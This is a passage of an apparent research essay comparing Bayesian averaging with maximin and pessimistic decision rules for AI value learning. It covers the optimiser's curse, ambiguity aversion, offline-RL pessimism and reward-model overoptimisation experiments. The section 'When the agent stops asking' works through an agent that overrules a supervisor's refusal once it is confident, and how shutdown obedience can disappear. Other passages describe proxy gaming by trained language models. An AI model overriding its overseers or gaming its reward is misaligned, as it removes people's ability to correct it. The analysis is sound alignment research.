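A Bayesian can answer that the agent must act on some estimate, and that 0.5 is right if the designers' two guesses are equally likely. The difference between a tested coin and an unknown one also shows up once the agent can learn, because evidence will move its estimate for the unknown coin but hardly change its estimate for the tested one. This answer works well when mistakes are small and frequent, but it helps less with a choice that the agent makes only once.

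### When there really is an opponent

A comment under Armstrong's post describes a case where planning for the worst is plainly correct. A vehicle has to get from A to B, and an opponent has a limited number of landmines to place along the possible routes, any of which may be a dud. If the driver can work out where the mines probably are, he should average over the possibilities as usual. If he knows only that the opponent wants to blow him up, he should use game theory and look for the worst distribution of mines, because the opponent will have chosen that one. The commenter asks whether this isn't a lot like maximising $\mu$.

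For example, suppose an opponent can mine one of two roads. A vehicle that drives over the mine sets it off with probability 0.9 on the firm north road and 0.3 on the muddy south road. If the driver always goes south, the opponent, expecting this, mines the south road, and the risk is 0.3. If the driver instead picks north at random with probability 0.25, the risk is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 when the mine is in the north and 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 when it is in the south. The opponent can't raise the risk above 0.225, and no other policy has a lower worst-case risk.

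The opponent's best strategy is also to mine the north road a quarter of the time. A driver who believed this and simply averaged would calculate a risk of 0.225 on either road, so he would have no reason to randomise. But if he always went south and the opponent found out, his risk would rise to 0.3. With fixed beliefs, a random choice is never better on average than the best of the options it mixes. The quantilizer is in the same position, because under the least favourable prior over hidden costs every action it might pick looks equally good.

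Demski relies on this point in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, where he argues that overcoming adversarial Goodhart seems to require randomising. Quantilization is a randomised strategy that appears to help, and he thinks any proposed solution to Goodhart's law should address the problems it helps with. But he concedes that this sort of reasoning is "more or less within the purview of Bayesianism". He objects that the simple story about representing uncertainty leaves it out.

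The Bayesian version gives the driver beliefs about how the opponent responds to his policy, instead of fixed beliefs about where the mine is. Suppose there is a probability $r$ that the opponent can predict his policy and counter it, and otherwise the mine is equally likely to be on either road. If he goes north with probability $x$, his risk is

$$r \max\{0.9x,\; 0.3(1-x)\} + (1-r)\{0.45x + 0.15(1-x)\}.$$

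For $r$ above one half, this is lowest at $x = 0.25$, so an expected-utility maximiser randomises exactly as the game theorist does. For $r$ below one half, it is lowest at $x = 0$, so the maximiser always goes south. Armstrong's argument works as he intended here, because the reason for caution is a possible fact about the world. The agent can give that fact a probability, and is cautious only when the probability is high enough.

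Usually there is no opponent. Wald described his decision problems as games against Nature, but noted that one can hardly say that Nature wants to maximise the statistician's losses. He thought it was perhaps not unreasonable to act as if it did, since Nature's choice is unknown. In value learning, it is not always obvious whether there is an opponent. People who game a proxy are opponents in the full sense, and so is a trained system that hides its goals. A search through a million plans involves no intent to deceive, but it finds the plans that the proxy overrates, so the errors the agent faces depend on its own policy, much as the mine does. A Bayesian who knew enough about the errors would include that dependence in the model.

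### The axioms of maximin expected utility

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave maximin a foundation that needs neither an opponent nor a disguised prior. They listed conditions on an agent's preferences and proved that an agent satisfies them exactly when it ranks options by

$$\min_{P \in C} E_P[u],$$

for some utility function $u$ and some closed, convex set $C$ of probability distributions. When $C$ has one member, this is ordinary expected utility.

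Most of their conditions are standard. The agent can compare any two options, its preferences are transitive and continuous, it never prefers an option that is worse in every case, and it isn't indifferent between everything. The new conditions concern mixtures. An expected-utility maximiser that prefers X to Y must also prefer a coin flip between X and Z to one between Y and Z, whatever Z is. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when Z is a certain payoff. They add *uncertainty aversion*, under which an agent that is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. The coin flip that was worth 5, between two options worth 0 each, is such a mixture.

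These conditions fit a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. In the urn used earlier to explain infra-Bayesian updating, 30 balls are red and 60 are blue or green in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but prefer betting on blue-or-green to betting on red-or-green. A maximin agent that considers every possible proportion has the same preferences.

| Bet | Worst-case value |
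|---|---|
| Red | 3.3 |
| Blue | 0 |
| Red or green | 3.3 |
| Blue or green | 6.7 |

No single probability distribution fits these preferences. The first implies that red is more likely than blue, but the second implies the opposite, since both of its options pay the same on green. The preferences also violate the statistician Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*, by which a payoff that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Here, raising the shared payoff on green from 0 to 10 reverses the choice.

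### Whether maximin agents can keep to a plan

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that ambiguity-averse preferences are irrational because they lead to absurd behaviour when decisions are spread over time. They judge rationality by whether a person would stand by her choices after someone explained them to her. A 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, gives their examples in full.

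All of them rely on the reversal described earlier, in which a maximin agent plans to bet on blue-or-green but prefers red once she hears that the ball is not green. Suppose she can either have the red-or-green bet for free or pay a small fee to get 10 if the ball is green and a choice between betting on red and blue if it isn't. She pays the fee, intending to choose blue, because that plan is worth 6.7 minus the fee. If she then hears that the ball is not green, she switches to red. She has therefore paid for the red-or-green bet she could have had for free, and is worse off by the fee whatever colour the ball is.

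An agent who foresees the switch can avoid this trap, but she will then turn down free information. She prefers to commit to blue-or-green without hearing the information, because she knows it would make her switch. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially odd in a theory usually justified by the agent's lack of reliable information.

She could also make herself stick to the plan whatever she hears, but then her choices depend on money she has already spent. Suppose she can pay an amount $S$ before the draw to raise her payoff on green from 0 to 10. If the ball isn't green, she then bets on red or blue. If $S$ is 3, she pays it and later bets on blue, for a worst case of 3.7. If $S$ is 4, she doesn't pay and later bets on red, for a worst case of 3.3. Her information and the stakes when she bets are the same in both cases. The only difference is that in the first she has already paid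 for a payoff on green, which she can no longer receive.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts the examples but not the conclusion drawn from them. He explains that a theory of cautious choice can have any two of these three features in full: it allows every kind of attitude to unknown odds, it makes choices depend only on what is still possible (*consequentialism*), and it makes the agent carry out its plans (*dynamic consistency*). Expected utility has the last two because it lacks the first.

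He agrees that an agent that fails to foresee its own reversals is irrational, but he attributes the refusal of free information to the value of commitment. If the agent could commit to betting on blue, she would be indifferent to hearing whether the ball is green. She stays ignorant only because the example gives her no other way to commit. He thinks that whether anyone should be embarrassed by this is a matter of the critics' own taste, not something a general principle of rationality settles.

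Other theorists keep dynamic consistency and give up something else. Epstein and Schneider restrict which sets of distributions an agent may have, so that such conflicts don't arise. Hanany and Klibanoff, in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, characterise update rules that preserve the original plan for a wide range of cautious preferences. Siniscalchi shares some of the critics' misgivings about this approach, because it makes the agent's beliefs after an observation depend on the whole decision problem and on what she had intended to do. Infra-Bayesian updating also keeps to the original plan, so it is open to the objection about sunk costs.

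Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's pattern as a misapplied habit. People often deal with others who can manipulate the odds, so distrusting unknown odds serves them well, and they carry the habit over to urns that nobody is manipulating. On this account, caution is justified against an opponent but is otherwise a mistake, which is close to where Armstrong's argument stood after the landmine example.

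An AI system can avoid some of these losses more easily than a person can, because its designers may be able to make it commit to a policy. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent lacks this protection because it recalculates its worst case at every step, so it could abandon a plan partway and lose by doing so. Their safety theorem still holds, because it concerns the action the agent takes at each step and doesn't assume that the agent will follow its earlier plans.

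## What caution costs, and whether asking avoids the choice

A designer who wants a conservative rule must decide how conservative to make it. The optimiser's curse remains if the rule is too weak, and the machine does nothing useful if it is too strict. Chris Gaskett found the second problem in his 2003 experiments, where planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Cohen and Hutter describe a milder rule that he also tested, in which the agent assumes that at each future step it will take the worst available action with some fixed probability, and the best one otherwise.

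For example, an agent might earn 10 points by walking five steps along a cliff. At each step, the best action is to walk on and the worst is to jump off, which loses 10 points. An agent that plans for the worst expects to jump at once, so it stays at home and scores 0. If it instead assumes a 5% chance of the worst action at each step, it expects a 77% chance of reaching the end, values the trip at 5.5 points and goes. If it assumes a chance above about 13%, it stays at home, and so misses 10 points if it would never have jumped.

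### Overestimates and underestimates

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, work out what an agent gains and loses by lowering its estimates. Their agent must choose a plan from a fixed set of records and cannot collect more. Let $f(x)$ be the true value of plan $x$ and $\hat f(x)$ its estimate. If $x^*$ is the best plan and $\hat x$ the one with the highest estimate, then

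$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \min_x \Big( [f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat f(x)] \Big) + \max_x\,[\hat f(x) - f(x)].$$

The first term is small if at least one good plan isn't badly underestimated, even if all the others are. The second is small only if no plan is badly overestimated, so one bad overestimate among a million plans can ruin the choice.

Pessimism exploits this asymmetry. Let $u(x)$ be a margin of error that holds with high probability, and let the agent subtract $\alpha\,u(x)$ from each estimate. It takes the records at face value when $\alpha = 0$ and is fully pessimistic when $\alpha = 1$. Its loss is then, with high probability, at most

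$$\min_x \Big( [f(x^*) - f(x)] + (1+\alpha)\,u(x) \Big) + (1-\alpha)\max_x u(x).$$

If some plan is within 0.02 of the best and has a margin of 0.05, while the least understood plan has a margin of 0.60, the bound is 0.67 at $\alpha = 0$, about 0.40 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.12 at $\alpha = 1$. Pessimism lowers the bound here because the records contain far more information about one good plan than about most of the others. If every plan had the same margin, the two effects would cancel and the bound would be the same at every $\alpha$. Pessimism would then subtract the same constant from every estimate, which, as Buckman and colleagues point out, doesn't change which plan is chosen.

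Their bound doesn't support their further claim that the best $\alpha$ generally lies between the two extremes. No plan's margin can exceed the largest margin, so raising $\alpha$ never makes the bound worse, and full pessimism always has the best guarantee. The case for a middle value has to come from actual losses. For example, a familiar plan might be worth exactly 0.5, while a new one is worth 0.9 but has an estimate of 0.85 and a margin of 0.4. Under full pessimism, the agent values the new plan at 0.45, rejects it and loses 0.4. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent values it at 0.65 and takes it.

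The main illustration has 1,000 actions. The first succeeds 99% of the time and was tried 10,000 times in the recorded data. The other 999 succeed 1% of the time and were tried once each. Some of those single tries will almost certainly have succeeded, which gives those actions a perfect record. An agent that trusts the raw averages picks one of them and succeeds 1% of the time. A pessimistic agent gives the first action a lower bound of about 0.97, and every action with a single try a lower bound below zero.

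A Bayesian would get this right too. With a flat prior over success rates, one success in one try gives an expected rate of 2/3, well below 0.99. The example therefore counts against trusting raw estimates, which no defender of averaging recommends. But if the well-tested action succeeded 60% of the time, the same Bayesian would instead choose an action that had succeeded on its only try. A hierarchical prior may not help, because single tries cannot distinguish a world where every action succeeds 1% of the time from one where 1% of the actions always succeed. An action that succeeded once would succeed again 1% of the time in the first world and every time in the second, so the choice depends on how much weight the prior gives each world. The pessimist chooses the well-tested action without having to settle those weights.

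### Who sets the amount

In practice the designers choose $\alpha$, with little evidence to guide them. Buckman and colleagues note that trying several values to see which works best requires running each resulting plan in the real environment, which their problem does not allow. In their own experiments they chose the settings by a small manual search, which someone with a single chance to act could not do.

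The experiments show that the wrong kind of caution leads to worse decisions. On a small grid, a pessimistic algorithm that accounted for its uncertainty about each move did better than all its rivals. A second pessimistic algorithm penalised any departure from the recorded behaviour, much as a quantilizer stays near its base distribution. It improved on plain imitation, but its penalty does not shrink as data grows, so it may never reach the best plan even with unlimited records. Buckman and colleagues regard the second rule as a version of the first with a crude, uniform margin of error.

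They could test only the second kind with neural networks, because they knew of no sound way to measure a network's uncertainty. Across four simple video games, it copied the players when the records came from good ones, and improved on them somewhat when the records were more varied. In Freeway, however, it barely beat imitation, while the agent with no caution played almost perfectly given moderately varied data.

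### Optimists with the same guarantee

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, question whether worst-case reasoning supports pessimism in the first place. They take the simplest version of the problem, in which the agent chooses once among several options. It has $n_i$ noisy observations of option $i$, with an average of $\hat\mu_i$, and picks the option with the highest value of

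$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

A negative $c$ makes the agent pessimistic about options it has seldom observed, a positive $c$ makes it optimistic, and $c = 0$ makes it neutral. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a regret much below $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of observations of the least-observed option. They also prove that every $c$ within a wide range around zero achieves this bound up to a logarithmic factor, so pessimistic and optimistic rules in that range do about equally well in the worst case over all problems.

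Suppose an agent must choose between two options. From thousands of observations, it estimates that the first is worth 0.5, but it has only one noisy observation of the second and knows almost nothing about its value. A pessimistic agent takes the first option and loses 0.4 if the second is really worth 0.9. An optimistic agent takes the second and loses 0.4 if it is really worth 0.1. In both cases, the worst loss depends on how little the agent knows about the second option.

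The rules do perform differently on individual problems. A pessimistic rule does well if at least one good option is well tested, whereas an optimistic rule needs all the worse options to be well tested, because it may otherwise overestimate one of them and choose it. Suppose there are ten options and five, chosen at random, are well tested. The optimistic rule's upper bound on regret can match or beat the pessimistic rule's only if those five are the five worst, a 1 in 252 chance. With only two options, the chance is 1 in 2. These figures compare bounds rather than actual performance, but in simulations Xiao and colleagues found that the share of problems on which the pessimistic rule actually did best also approached 100% as the number of options grew.

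That argument is about frequency, so it needs a distribution over problems, which is a kind of prior. Xiao and colleagues looked for a criterion that doesn't need a prior. They first proved that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best achievable regret on every problem. Any rule that does well on one problem does arbitrarily worse than some other reasonable rule on another.

The criterion that finally favours pessimism divides the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the value of the best option, supposing that somebody has told the agent which option it is. Let $b_i$ be the margin of error for option $i$. If all the margins hold and the pessimist chooses option $j$, then

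$$\mu_j \;\ge\; \hat\mu_j - b_j \;\ge\; \hat\mu_{*} - b_{*} \;\ge\; \mu_{*} - 2b_{*},$$

where the star marks the best option. The pessimist loses at most twice the margin on the best option, however little it knows about the rest. Neither the optimist nor the neutral agent has such a guarantee, and their regret can be arbitrarily large by this measure.

The criterion is reasonable, but it discounts the losses from pessimism in the cases where pessimism does worst, when the best option is one that nobody has tried. Anyone who adopts it has already decided that missing a very good but unfamiliar option is forgivable. Xiao and colleagues claim only that the criterion describes when pessimism helps.

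Safety settings provide a more direct reason to favour a pessimistic agent. Suppose outcomes are scored from 0, for a catastrophe, to 1, and the usual policy scores 0.99. An untried plan can then gain at most 0.01 and may lose 0.99. Pessimism suits this situation because a well-tested option is already nearly the best. But this reason depends on the stakes, so a Bayesian averaging agent that knew the scale would also need to be very confident before it abandoned the usual policy.

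### Weighing the mean against the tail

A designer can also choose a point between averaging and the worst case. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, start with an agent that has watched somebody perform a task and has a posterior over the reward functions that might explain what it saw. They choose the plan $\pi$ that maximises

$$\lambda\,E[V(\pi)] + (1-\lambda)\,T[V(\pi)].$$

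Here $V(\pi)$ is the plan's value, which varies with the reward function, $E$ is its average over the posterior, and $T$ is its average over only the worst few percent of the posterior, say 5%. $T$ has a long history of use in finance, where it is called *conditional value at risk*. With $\lambda = 1$ the rule is Bayesian averaging, and with $\lambda = 0$ it uses only $T$.

In one example, a bold plan is worth 10 under 95% of the posterior and −30 under the rest. A moderate plan is worth 7 and −3 in the same two cases, and an idle plan is worth 2 in both.

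| Plan | Mean | Worst 5% | Score at λ = 0.8 | Score at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 8.0 | −30.0 | 0.4 | −18.6 |
| Moderate | 6.5 | −3.0 | 4.6 | −0.2 |
| Idle | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The agent chooses the bold plan when $\lambda$ is above about 0.95, the moderate one between 0.53 and 0.95, and the idle one below 0.53. At $\lambda = 0.8$ it will give up at most a quarter of a point of the mean for each point it gains in the tail. A positive $\lambda$ therefore rules out the unlimited sacrifices that Armstrong objected to in a pure minimum.

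The rule is still a form of maximin. At $\lambda = 0.8$, a plan's score equals its average under the least favourable probabilities that keep every hypothesis between 0.8 and 4.8 times its posterior probability. For the bold plan, the total probability of the bad hypotheses rises from 5% to 24%. The rule therefore protects the agent against moderate errors in its posterior. But a true hypothesis with a posterior probability of one in a million will still have almost no effect on the score, and one that is missing from the posterior will have no effect.

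Brown and colleagues tested the rule on a factory machine that wears out. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost, while leaving them alone is usually cheap but occasionally ruinous, especially when the machine is old. When the agent averaged over 2,000 sampled reward functions, it never replaced anything. When it considered only the worst 1%, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes did so in younger ones. Settings in between greatly improved results in the worst cases while making the average slightly worse.

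In a second test, an agent saw one demonstration that crossed only white squares, and had to decide whether to take a shortcut over red ones. The averaging version took it. Two other versions looked only at the tail. The one that measured its results relative to the demonstrator's avoided red completely, while the one that used absolute values crossed one red square, because white squares might be bad too. So a designer who has picked $\lambda$ must still choose a reference point, as with Alice's robot.

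The new rule had better mean and tail performance than two older methods, one designed for the worst case and one for the average. Brown and colleagues computed these results over the same posterior that their rule optimised, so the test shows that the optimisation works but not what happens when the posterior is wrong. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the rule to policy gradients, a standard way of training policies. It reports large gains over other imitation methods when there are too few demonstrations to determine the reward.

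Brown and colleagues let the user choose $\lambda$ to suit the task. For example, a car that meets an unknown object on the road should be more cautious than a vacuum cleaner that meets an unknown pattern on the floor. Choosing $\lambda$ is similar to following Armstrong's advice to ask how much people would give up to avoid a problem, but one value of $\lambda$ covers every danger, so the user doesn't have to list them.

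### Finding out first

So far the agent has had to act on what it already knows. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Armstrong's example of the robot that goes left for ever assumes the robot can never learn which goal is right. If it can gather evidence about the true reward, Shah argued, maximising its current average is almost always a mistake. Armstrong agreed that things go wrong when an agent that could be learning acts as if it couldn't.

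Over 1,000 turns the robot expects 501 points if it goes left straight away. If it first learned which square counts, it could earn a point on every remaining turn, so it should be willing to spend up to 499 turns on finding out. In general, the *value of information* from some evidence $e$ is

$$E_e\Big[\max_a E[U(a) \mid e]\Big] - \max_a E[U(a)].$$

The value of information is the agent's average result if it sees the evidence before choosing, minus its average result if it chooses now. This value is never negative, because the agent could always ignore the evidence.

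In the earlier example, the system was 80% sure its users wanted long answers rather than accurate ones. Averaging favoured the padded answer, which scored 4 on average, and maximin favoured the short one, which scored at least 2. If the system can ask and the user always answers truthfully, it scores 10 when the user wants length and 7 when the user wants accuracy. The average rises to 9.4 and the worst case to 7. Asking is now the best choice under both rules, which also lead to the same answer after either reply. If the user gives the wrong reply 10% of the time, the average with asking is 8.2, so an averaging system should ask unless asking itself lowers the score by more than 4.2 points.

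The two rules disagree again when the agent can learn only by trying something. In the earlier example with four world-models, the 95% pessimist rejected the new plan because of model C, where it was worth 0.1 and the familiar plan 0.5. Suppose the agent could try the new plan for a tenth of the time, learn which model is true, and then keep the better plan. On average this is worth 0.84, compared with 0.80 for committing to the new plan at once. But under model C the trial lowers the result from 0.50 to 0.46, so the pessimist refuses. A pessimist values information only if it would improve the result under the worst model it considers. Here it can't, because the familiar plan is already better under C, so even a very short trial lowers the result.

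For this reason, agents that learn by exploring often assume the best instead. Cohen and Hutter based their agent on an earlier optimistic one but replaced its maximum over world-models with a minimum, so their agent needs a mentor.

Exploring can also cause the disaster. Some earlier methods for robust planning assume that the agent already knows roughly what every action does in every situation. Cohen and Hutter observe that an agent could learn this only by experiencing every failure the plan is supposed to avoid. An averaging agent would account for the risk before exploring, but it would calculate that risk from the same probabilities that exploring is meant to improve.

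### When the agent stops asking

Asking people is usually safer than experimenting. Some researchers hoped that a machine uncertain about values would accept correction for as long as it runs. Yudkowsky argued that it would not, and called this the problem of *fully updated deference*. An averaging agent defers to people because it can learn about the true utility from their reactions. Once it has learned all it expects to learn from them, it has no reason to defer. It may still be very uncertain, but it treats the remaining uncertainty like a coin flip and maximises the average utility.

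Suppose an action is worth 10 if the agent has understood its users and −20 if it hasn't. The agent can go ahead or ask a supervisor, who judges correctly 90% of the time. If the agent is 80% sure it has understood, going ahead is worth 4 on average and asking is worth 6.8. At 97%, going ahead is worth 9.1 and asking 8.7, because the supervisor would now block more good actions than bad ones. Above about 95%, going ahead is the better choice, and the agent would do so even if the supervisor said no, because it would think the refusal was probably a mistake.

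A defender of averaging can reply that this is how a good adviser should behave. If the agent's 97% is calibrated, its users are better off when it overrules the supervisor than when it is forced to obey. People's wishes also change, so a realistic agent would continue to have things to learn.

The reply depends on the agent's probabilities. Carey argued in 2018 that a value learner's incentive to obey a shutdown command can disappear if the programmers make a mistake in the prior or in the reward functions the agent considers. In the earlier example, all five candidate utility functions omit the same variable and give the same harmful action the highest score. No answer from a supervisor could change the agent's ranking, so the value of asking is zero. A maximin agent with these candidates wouldn't ask either. Carey concluded that designers should look for systems that obey a shutdown command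 under weaker assumptions. Such a system might, for instance, need only one small, carefully checked component to work, even if the prior is wrong.

The designers could instead add a hypothesis that the supervisor sees a danger the agent cannot model. If they move one percentage point of probability in the 97% case from the good outcome to a ruinous one worth −1,000, going ahead is worth −1 on average and asking is worth 7.6, so the agent asks, and it obeys if the answer is no. A probability of one in 2,000 would be enough. This is Armstrong's method of writing the reason for caution into the prior, and it works well here. But somebody has to choose the size of the loss, and the agent will stop asking if later evidence makes the hypothesis much less probable.

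Cohen and Hutter's agent also asks for help less and less over time, but it remains pessimistic when it stops asking. When it does ask, the mentor acts in its place, whereas the supervisor in the example has to judge whether an agent's plan is safe. Cohen and Hutter warn that people may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry out such a sequence on their own.

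## What experiments with learned reward models show

A language model trained against a reward model optimises a fixed estimate of what people want and learns nothing more from them, much like an agent that has stopped asking people about their preferences. Researchers can control how hard the model optimises, which makes reward models convenient for testing both Bayesian averaging and conservative decision rules.

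### A large model in place of the truth

Such a test needs the true value of every answer, and asking people about each one is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* model. It marked which answer it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

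They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the system writes $n$ answers and gives the one with the highest proxy score, which is also how a program can approximate a quantilizer. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score $R$ followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

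The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data.

Both curves rise and then fall. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that value, where the KL divergence is four times what it was at the peak. For reinforcement learning the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. The divergence of best-of-n is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which grows slowly with $n$. If the gold score peaked at 4 nats, best-of-n would reach the peak with about 150 answers, and by the formula it would need about 24 million to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000.

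Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had diverged from its starting point. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, although Goodhart's curse is supposed to get worse with capability. However, this comparison holds divergence fixed, and a more capable system may find better ways to use the same divergence once its reward model covers harder tasks.

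Kwa and colleagues noted that independent, light-tailed noise would not cause this fall. Shrinking the proxies' scores to correct for such noise would therefore not be enough.

The gold model is also a learned model. If it overrates long answers as much as the proxy does, padding counts as real improvement and the experiment shows no fall in the gold score. Because the gold model is a larger network of the same family as the proxy, it is much closer to being among the proxy's hypotheses than human judgement is, so the set-up favours methods that need realizability.

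Later work found similar patterns with other judges and model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the trained system's answers, even for methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They propose a revised law, derived from an upper bound on performance, that explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

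### Ensembles as a rough posterior

Comparing averaging with caution requires several hypotheses about the reward. An easy way to get them is to train an *ensemble*, a set of reward models trained for the same task from different random starting points. If each model is treated as an equally probable hypothesis, the ensemble serves as a rough posterior. Bayesian averaging then maximises the mean of the models' scores, and maximin maximises the lowest score. A common intermediate rule maximises the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

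Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 9, 8, 9, 8 and 1, and another answer 6, 6, 5, 6 and 5.

| Answer | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.0 | 1 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| Second | 5.6 | 5 | 0.24 | 5.5 |

The mean ranks the first answer higher, while the other two rules rank the second higher. The penalised mean switches to the second answer once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.16.

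These rules score each answer separately, so the minimum here is itself a reward function, like Armstrong's $\mu$. The experiments therefore don't test the approach of Cohen and Hutter's agent, which plans against the worst hypothesis over a whole policy.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared all three rules. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their proxies at most 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, which differed only in the random values of their final layer and the order of their training data. Because human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues also ran a second version in which they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons.

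With best-of-n sampling on up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles beat the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the penalised mean showed no over-optimisation with either kind of label, but the plain mean did with noisy labels.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 removed the rest without noticeably reducing performance. In the noisy version, a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance a lot.

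Coste and colleagues also measured how much the ensemble's members disagreed about the system's answers. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but only by about 20% during training on the penalised mean. The system trained on the mean was moving towards answers that some members overrated, and averaging did little to prevent this. This is the clearest experimental evidence for caution over averaging. But all three rules improved greatly on a single reward model, so much of the benefit came from having several hypotheses, which advocates of averaging and of caution both recommend.

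### Errors that the members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They mostly used preferences from real people and varied how much the ensemble's members differed. For each of three model sizes, they trained five language models from scratch and turned each into five reward models, giving 25 reward models per task.

All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed much more about the answers an optimiser picked out. When two reward models built from different original language models each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Ensembles built from separately trained language models were therefore more robust than ensembles whose members shared one. In a summarising task with the largest models, using the mean score of the first kind of ensemble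 led to summaries that beat the starting model's 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% when the members shared one original language model and 85.3% for a single reward model.

The choice between averaging and caution mattered less. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between the rules. Taking the mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, and taking the minimum was generally worse. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only for smaller reward models in the summarising task.

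The difference from Coste's result may be partly due to the amount of optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues chose among at most 64 answers, a divergence of about 3.2 nats, while Coste and colleagues went to 8.4 nats. The artificial label errors in Coste's experiments may also have made individual reward models easier to exploit. Practice has varied too. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes an ensemble that needs fewer resources because several small output layers share one model. It uses the minimum, on the grounds that this is better suited to limiting uncertainty and simpler to implement.

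Taking the minimum also brought back the problem of the reference point. A reward model is trained on comparisons, and its predicted probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a question therefore changes no prediction. Each member of an ensemble can have its own zero point for each question, which makes the lowest of their scores meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

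No rule helped with errors that the ensemble members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality, but became short and left out numbers when rewarded for factual accuracy, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. The ensemble members rewarded the same habits, so the variance of their scores did not reveal the errors, and even the lowest score would have been high.

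Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the border between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from their training data. Optimisation moves the system into those distant regions, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Five networks trained on the same comparisons are therefore a poor approximation to a posterior. The failure of their mean or minimum is not an argument against averaging over a good posterior or applying maximin to a wider set.

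This experiment also shows how a stand-in for the truth can hide over-optimisation. One of the models used to score answers was a larger reward model trained on the same human data as the proxies. Scores from a separate language model that had not been trained on those data showed more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

### Caution as a sliding scale

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and the penalised mean are all versions of a single formula. They imagine an opponent who can make low rewards more probable than the system believes, at a price proportional to the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old. If $\beta$ is the price per nat, an answer with uncertain reward $r$ is then worth

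$$-\beta \ln E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When the penalty for changing the probabilities is very large, the formula gives the mean reward. When the penalty is close to zero, the opponent puts all the probability on the lowest reward, so the formula gives that reward. For penalties in between, if the rewards are normally distributed, it gives exactly the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance.

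The rewards an ensemble assigns to an answer need not be normally distributed. Suppose eight of ten members score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −1 because of a flaw. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| Price β | Full formula | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.20 |

The penalised mean and maximin agree when the opponent is weak. When it is strong, the penalised mean drops below −1, the worst score any ensemble member gave, and no set of probabilities over the members could produce an average that low. A large variance penalty can therefore be more pessimistic than maximin.

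Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula with the signs reversed, which raises the value of uncertain answers, and they call that version Bayesian. It assumes that the chance of an answer counting as optimal grows exponentially with its reward, so a small chance of a very high reward gets extra weight. The Bayesian averaging that Armstrong defends averages the reward itself, which adds no bonus or penalty for uncertainty.

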